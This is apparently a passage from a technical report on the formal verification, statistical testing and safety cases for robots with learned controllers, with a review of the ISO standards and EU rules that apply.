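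Lin and colleagues also studied a simulated lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse the longer it drives without headlights. For one controller, 10,000 random runs from every state on a grid missed many unsafe states that their calculation found. In a simpler test with a neural network controller, an established set-propagation tool produced danger zones 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. The rover has only three state variables, so using a grid is still practical.

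The error limits can always be made wide enough to include every error that occurs, but this makes the result more cautious. Widening them works when an estimate is a little off, but not when a vision system misses an obstacle completely. If the wall robot's camera reading shows five clear metres when the wall is one metre away, the error is four metres, and no useful controller is provably safe with an error limit that wide.

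When the size of the error depends on where the robot is, separate limits for each region can be tighter. Geng, Waite and colleagues set separate conformal limits for different parts of the track in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The limits held in about 95 per cent of 2,000 test runs, as intended. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 per cent narrower in total than with the best limits based on time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48 for a system with two state variables.

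Another solution is to replace the camera with a network that generates the image for any state, so that the verifier can analyse the whole loop. Earlier versions of this method also fed the network random numbers to vary the images, and the verifier had to allow for every value. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random numbers, which made the bounds on the safety score 1.9 to 69 times narrower. They also split the set of starting states along whichever variable most affects the controller's actions. For a cart and pole, this reduced the undecided share of the set from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent in the same computing time.

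These proofs cover 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the cart and pole, and they apply to the loop with the generated images. In three of the four tasks, the simulated robot's path with the real camera images differed from its path with the generated ones by less than 1 per cent of the range of each variable, on average over 20 starts. For a braking car, the average difference was 4.45 per cent. The difference on a single run could be larger, so a collision is still possible in the loop with the real camera images. The generator receives only two numbers, such as distance and speed, so it cannot add a pedestrian or a change in the light.

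### Rules that leave something out

A rule can refer only to what the model contains. The rules in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* use LiDAR distances and the robot's position, which is enough for avoiding walls. They cannot prohibit a glass from standing near the edge of a table, because the LiDAR readings do not identify a glass. Manganaris and colleagues observe that complete specifications get harder to write as the robot's surroundings get harder to model. The rules are therefore least reliable for robots in homes and streets, where people most need them.

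A robot can also satisfy a rule without doing anything useful, and checking only the rule won't reveal this. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. If it has no other goal, its best strategy is never to leave. Real cases, like the over-cautious Turtlebot network, are less extreme. In one simulated navigation task in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, a run-time guard reduced the rate of safety violations from 2.7 per cent to zero, but the robot's success rate fell from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

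### The network on the chip

Verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the robot's chip rounds every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that exploit this difference to disprove claims made by a complete verifier.

Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem, because the result of a sum on a chip also depends on the precision and the order of the additions. In double precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but in single precision it is 0, because single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result to trigger deliberate misclassification. The network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent in double precision and 0.11 per cent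 in single precision. Another of their networks went from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, which changed the order of the additions.

They tested ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. Every set-up missed at least two of the sabotaged networks.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to behave like this by accident. Rounding a distance of about one metre to single precision changes it by less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, far less than a small safety margin in the proof would cover. The risk is greater for a controller that picks the highest-scoring action, since a tiny change can decide a near-tie, and greater still if the buyer doesn't trust the controller's supplier. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could be sound for the deployed network if the chip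 always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly copies that order and the chip's precision and rounding. Robots with parallel processors often do not meet this condition.

### Large policies that work from images

Closed-loop tools work best on feedforward networks with up to about a thousand neurons and a few inputs. Verisig could handle about 40 of the racing car's 1,081 laser readings, and analysing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent working out which wall each ray might hit, so a faster network verifier would have helped very little.

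Many current robot controllers are far larger. Vision-language-action models use transformers to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Diffusion policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement by running a large network repeatedly, so errors in the bounds can grow with each run. Manganaris and colleagues describe both kinds as largely opaque to current verifiers. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025) addresses stability, but a stable robot can still hit something on its way. According to *LEAP* (November 2026), the only way to test an action from a vision-language-action model is still to run it on the robot.

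The existing proofs cover small parts of such systems. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, a large model passes a short list of numbers to a module with two layers of 32 units, which also receives the safety sensors' readings and chooses the action. The verifier checks the module for every possible list, so the result holds even if the large model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. When the large model was a vision-language-action model, the verifier certified 91.2 per cent of the module's possible inputs, and a run-time guard checked the actions for the rest. The certificate is statistical, with a target of 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs lead to an action that breaks a rule.

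Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, come closer to a large image-based policy. They studied how much a robot arm's commands change if its camera rotates by up to a degree and moves by up to a millimetre on each axis. Their controller uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion. A standard image network compresses the picture into 32 numbers, and they propagated zonotopes only through the small network that follows. Training that network to keep the zonotopes small reduced the 99 per cent conformal limit on the change in the command from 0.191 to 0.111, in the controller's own units.

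That limit comes from 200 recorded starting situations, each with a random camera shift, because the zonotopes were much too wide to use directly. It does not cover collisions, since the analysis contains no model of the arm's motion. The method produced a controller with at least 85 per cent success on only three of ten tasks, compared with one for ordinary training.

### Testing the assumptions

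Formal-methods researchers can reply that every safety argument makes assumptions, and that a proof at least puts them in writing so other people can test them. For example, the racing car's sensor model specified what each ray should measure, so the team could compare real scans with it and find the missing rays. Covering the surfaces then reduced crashes from 44 to 11 in 120 runs. When the team removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the verified controller that had crashed every time in the real hallway was safe in only 24 per cent of runs.

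A monitor can also detect a broken assumption long before the robot fails. The 60-step proof for the original wall robot relies on a one-centimetre limit. A slope twice as steep breaks that limit, but the robot does not collide until step 37. A test that recorded only collisions would give no warning, while a monitor that compares each position with the predicted range could detect the problem after the first step, leaving 3.6 seconds to react.

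The reply is convincing for assumptions about measured quantities, but tests of those assumptions provide only statistical evidence. If the one-centimetre limit holds throughout 99 independent runs, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in at most 3 per cent of runs. A proof that depends on the limit cannot support a claim of a much lower collision rate without further evidence about runs in which it fails.

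The reply is weaker for assumptions that nobody thought to write down. For example, verifiers did not model the order in which a chip adds numbers until researchers built networks to exploit it.

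## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The assumptions behind a proof need their own evidence, usually from tests. A safety case brings the proof and the tests together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim.

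The claim that a system is adequately safe is too vague for any test result to support directly. Engineers therefore make the claim more precise and split it into sub-claims, until evidence can support or refute each one. They must also justify each split, because the sub-claims might all be true without implying the claim above them.

### A short case for a guarded robot

Suppose a learned network drives the wall robot around a warehouse. A barrier filter limits the robot's speed towards any wall to d − 0.2, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. The engineers define "acceptably safe" as touching a wall in at most 1 per cent of trips, and they want 95 per cent confidence. The robot cannot touch a wall while certain conditions hold, so they only need to show that those conditions rarely fail.

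| Sub-claim | Rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| While the conditions hold, the robot stays at least 5 cm from every wall | Proof | One-step calculation for the filter |
| The network cannot send a command to the wheels except through the filter | Run-time guard | Inspection of the wiring and the filter's code |
| In at least 99.05% of trips, the floor moves the robot by at most 1 cm per step, the distance sensor is right to within 5 cm and the filter is never late | Physical trials | 338 trips, no condition broken |
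| In at least 99.95% of trips, the robot stays out of gaps under half a metre, where the filter might find no permitted speed | Simulation | 10,000 trips on a map of the warehouse, no narrow gap entered |

The zero-failure bound gives 96 per cent confidence in the sub-claim tested by the physical trials and 99 per cent in the one tested by the simulated trips. These sub-claims permit failure rates of 0.95 and 0.05 per cent, which add up to the 1 per cent in the top claim. Their risks of error, 4 and 1 per cent, add up to 5 per cent.

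If the robot drove 299 trips without touching a wall, that would support the same top claim without a proof or a simulator. With the longer argument, though, engineers can treat a logged sensor error of 6 centimetres as a warning even if the robot touches nothing, and they can see which evidence they have to replace when they change a part.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term defeater for a reason why a claim might not be supported. Scraping a wall on every tenth trip would contradict the top claim. If staff leave pallets in the aisles and the simulator's map omits them, the robot may still avoid narrow gaps, but the simulated trips are no longer evidence that it does. The engineers could add pallets to the map or measure the gaps during the physical trips. Missing hazards are another source of doubt. This case covers only walls, so it gives no reason to let the robot work near people.

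### Checking the methods against each other

A test or a proof can also be wrong, and comparing several methods is one way to find out. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) did this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* with BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that hands an object to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The team set a target of 95 per cent of handovers succeeding in a factory and 60 per cent in a laboratory.

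A model checker calculated the probability of success from a small model of the robot and the person. A simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated head and hand. In the physical experiments, ten volunteers did ten handovers each.

| Method | First result | Main errors in the model | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | almost 100% | Perfect grip; sensors could try again for 100 seconds | 88.0% |
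| Simulation | 80 of 100 | Far too many dropped objects; sensor errors missing | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Experiments | 88 of 100 | – | – |

The simulated robot dropped the object in about a fifth of runs, which the formal model did not allow for. The real robot dropped it three times in 100 separate grip tests, so both the simulation and the formal model were wrong. In later experiments with volunteers, the robot missed a gentle pull in 7 of 98 handovers and misjudged the position of the hand in 3.

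The team entered these sensor error rates in the formal model, but the result stayed near 100 per cent. The rates had been measured over whole handovers, but the model applied them to single readings, which the robot could repeat. Limiting the robot to one reading per handover lowered the result to 90.0 per cent. Including dropped objects lowered it to 88.2 per cent, and including a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulated runs lowered it to 88.0 per cent.

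The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models now contain failure rates from the experiments. The model checker's answer is just the product of the success rates that the team entered:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

Webster and colleagues report a combined result of 87.9 ± 0.1 per cent. But 88 successes in 100 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 94 per cent. That range is enough to show that the robot misses the factory target and meets the laboratory one.

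The disagreements between the methods were more useful. The simulation exposed the crash. At the rate seen in simulation, 100 physical trials would have about a four in five chance of missing it. The robot broke its speed limit at the start of a run in 63 of 500 cases in simulation and 20 of 98 in the experiments. The formal model did not include speed, so it could not reveal this. Only the experiments tested the speed limit near people, because the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot.

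In the experiments, the robot also failed in 10 of 98 cases to hand the object to a person who was ready. This never happened in the simulation, where the checking software defined "ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", which hid every sensor error.

The model checker proved that the robot never hands over the object when the person is not ready. The experiments never tested this case, because every volunteer was ready every time. But the model assumed an attentive person and sensors that never report readiness by mistake, so the proof gives little information about what happens when the person is distracted.

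### What the standards and the law require

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. According to Salako and Muhammad, the standard requires verification and testing down to individual software units, and has rules for arguing from an existing component's service record that it is "proven in use". The standard recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of the four rating levels, but does not require it.

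A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if its vision system does not recognise a person carrying a ladder. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings and calls for verification and validation before and after release. Random trials suit this purpose because the main question is how often such situations cause harm. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, with guidance on building convincing safety arguments. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires a formal proof.

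ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind an autonomous vehicle's safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an approach that sets objectives without prescribing how developers must show they have met them. It therefore allows both proof and statistical testing, provided the developer can justify the choice.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, including inherently safe design and risk reduction measures. Part 2 covers the robot's integration and use, according to the Belgian research centre Sirris. The standard sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops. It does not require a formal proof or statistical test of the controller that performs the task, so a learned controller fits the standard better with a separate guard than without one.

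Walking robots need different rules because they can fall if they stop. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, but only in workplaces closed to the public. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft. Work on a European version began in January 2026 (DIN, *prEN ISO 25785-1*). According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September buyers' guide examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. One of them, a new edition of the service-robot standard ISO 13482, had reached final approval. Jin's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but that standard measures performance rather than safety.

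China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists some of their requirements, including a success rate of at least 90 per cent when one arm grasps rigid objects and a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. One of the six standards describes a shared simulation platform for tests. The grasping requirement is statistical, and 29 grasps without a failure would support it at 95 per cent confidence. But it measures how well the robot does its task, and a robot that meets it could still injure someone by dropping one object in ten. Mandatory safety standards are at an earlier stage. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine such standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety.

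The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, before the standards for walking robots will be ready. It has a special category for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that manufacturers must have a third party assess these systems. If such a system is built into a larger machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system.

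For the warehouse robot, the fixed filter provides the safety function and the network only drives the robot, so on a plain reading the network falls outside this category. A learned detector that stops a robot when it detects a person would fall within the category if the detector counts as self-evolving. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale qualifies.

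The regulation also limits what an evolving control system may do. The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These requirements mention neither formal proof nor statistical testing. A proved invariant set would be strong evidence that a robot stays within its movement space, whereas trials could show only that it rarely leaves.

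The EU's AI Act would have added duties on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity, but in 2026 lawmakers removed machinery from its high-risk rules to avoid duplication. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, argues that workers' protection is less certain in the meantime. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards until then, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

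### When the controller changes

Retraining produces a new controller and, as with the Turtlebot networks, can break properties that the old one satisfied. The EU regulation counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. A planned update can therefore fall outside this definition and still invalidate the old evidence.

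Repeating all the verification and testing is the most reliable response to a change in the controller. A verifier may need only seconds for a small network, but physical trials take as long as they did the first time. If the warehouse robot's network were retrained every night, the robot would have to make 338 test trips each morning before it could start work.

The safety case shows how much of this the engineers can avoid. The filter's proof remains valid. The simulated trips must be repeated because the new network may choose different routes, but this takes only computing time. The engineers can reuse the old physical trips only if they can show that the new network visits the same places at similar speeds. The slope of a floor does not depend on the network, but a network that starts using the loading ramp will meet slopes that the old trips never covered, and one that drives faster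 may increase the sensor error. Bayesian methods for reusing old evidence likewise depend on confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Developers can also deploy the new controller in stages, so that few people are exposed to it at first. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the assessor calculates how likely a vehicle is to get through a limited future period without failure. Safe operation in that period then supports a longer one. Suppose 299 clean trips have shown that a robot fails in at most 1 per cent of trips. The chance of a failure in the next ten trips is then at most about 10 per cent. If the developer instead released 100 robots that each made 20 trips a day, there could be 20 failures on the first day.

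Staged deployment still tests the new controller on whoever is nearby. Starting at night in an empty building reduces the danger, but those trips are weaker evidence that the controller is safe during the day, when people and pallets are in the way.

A controller that learns continuously may change before the evidence about any one version is complete. Engineers can release its updates in batches, or let the network keep learning behind a fixed filter. The second option also fits the EU's ban on machines making hazardous changes to themselves, as long as the conditions for the filter's proof still hold.

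### Do safety cases make machines safer?

Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, object that a safety case mainly documents its writers' confidence. They argue that writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

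Bloomfield and colleagues want authors to record personal bias as a possible source of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. A serious counter-case would address the objection. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the confidence left after considering every doubt is still a research topic. In many cases, assessors simply judge that a doubt is no longer significant, and biased assessors can do that too easily.

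The BERT 2 study supports the view that assurance work can improve a robot. The faults it uncovered led Webster and colleagues to recommend a speed limit when the robot resets, more robust sensing and recovery from software faults. They found these faults by comparing methods, which they could have done without writing a safety case. If they had stopped after the first model check, they could have used a correct calculation to support a safety case for factory use of a robot that fails in about one handover out of eight.
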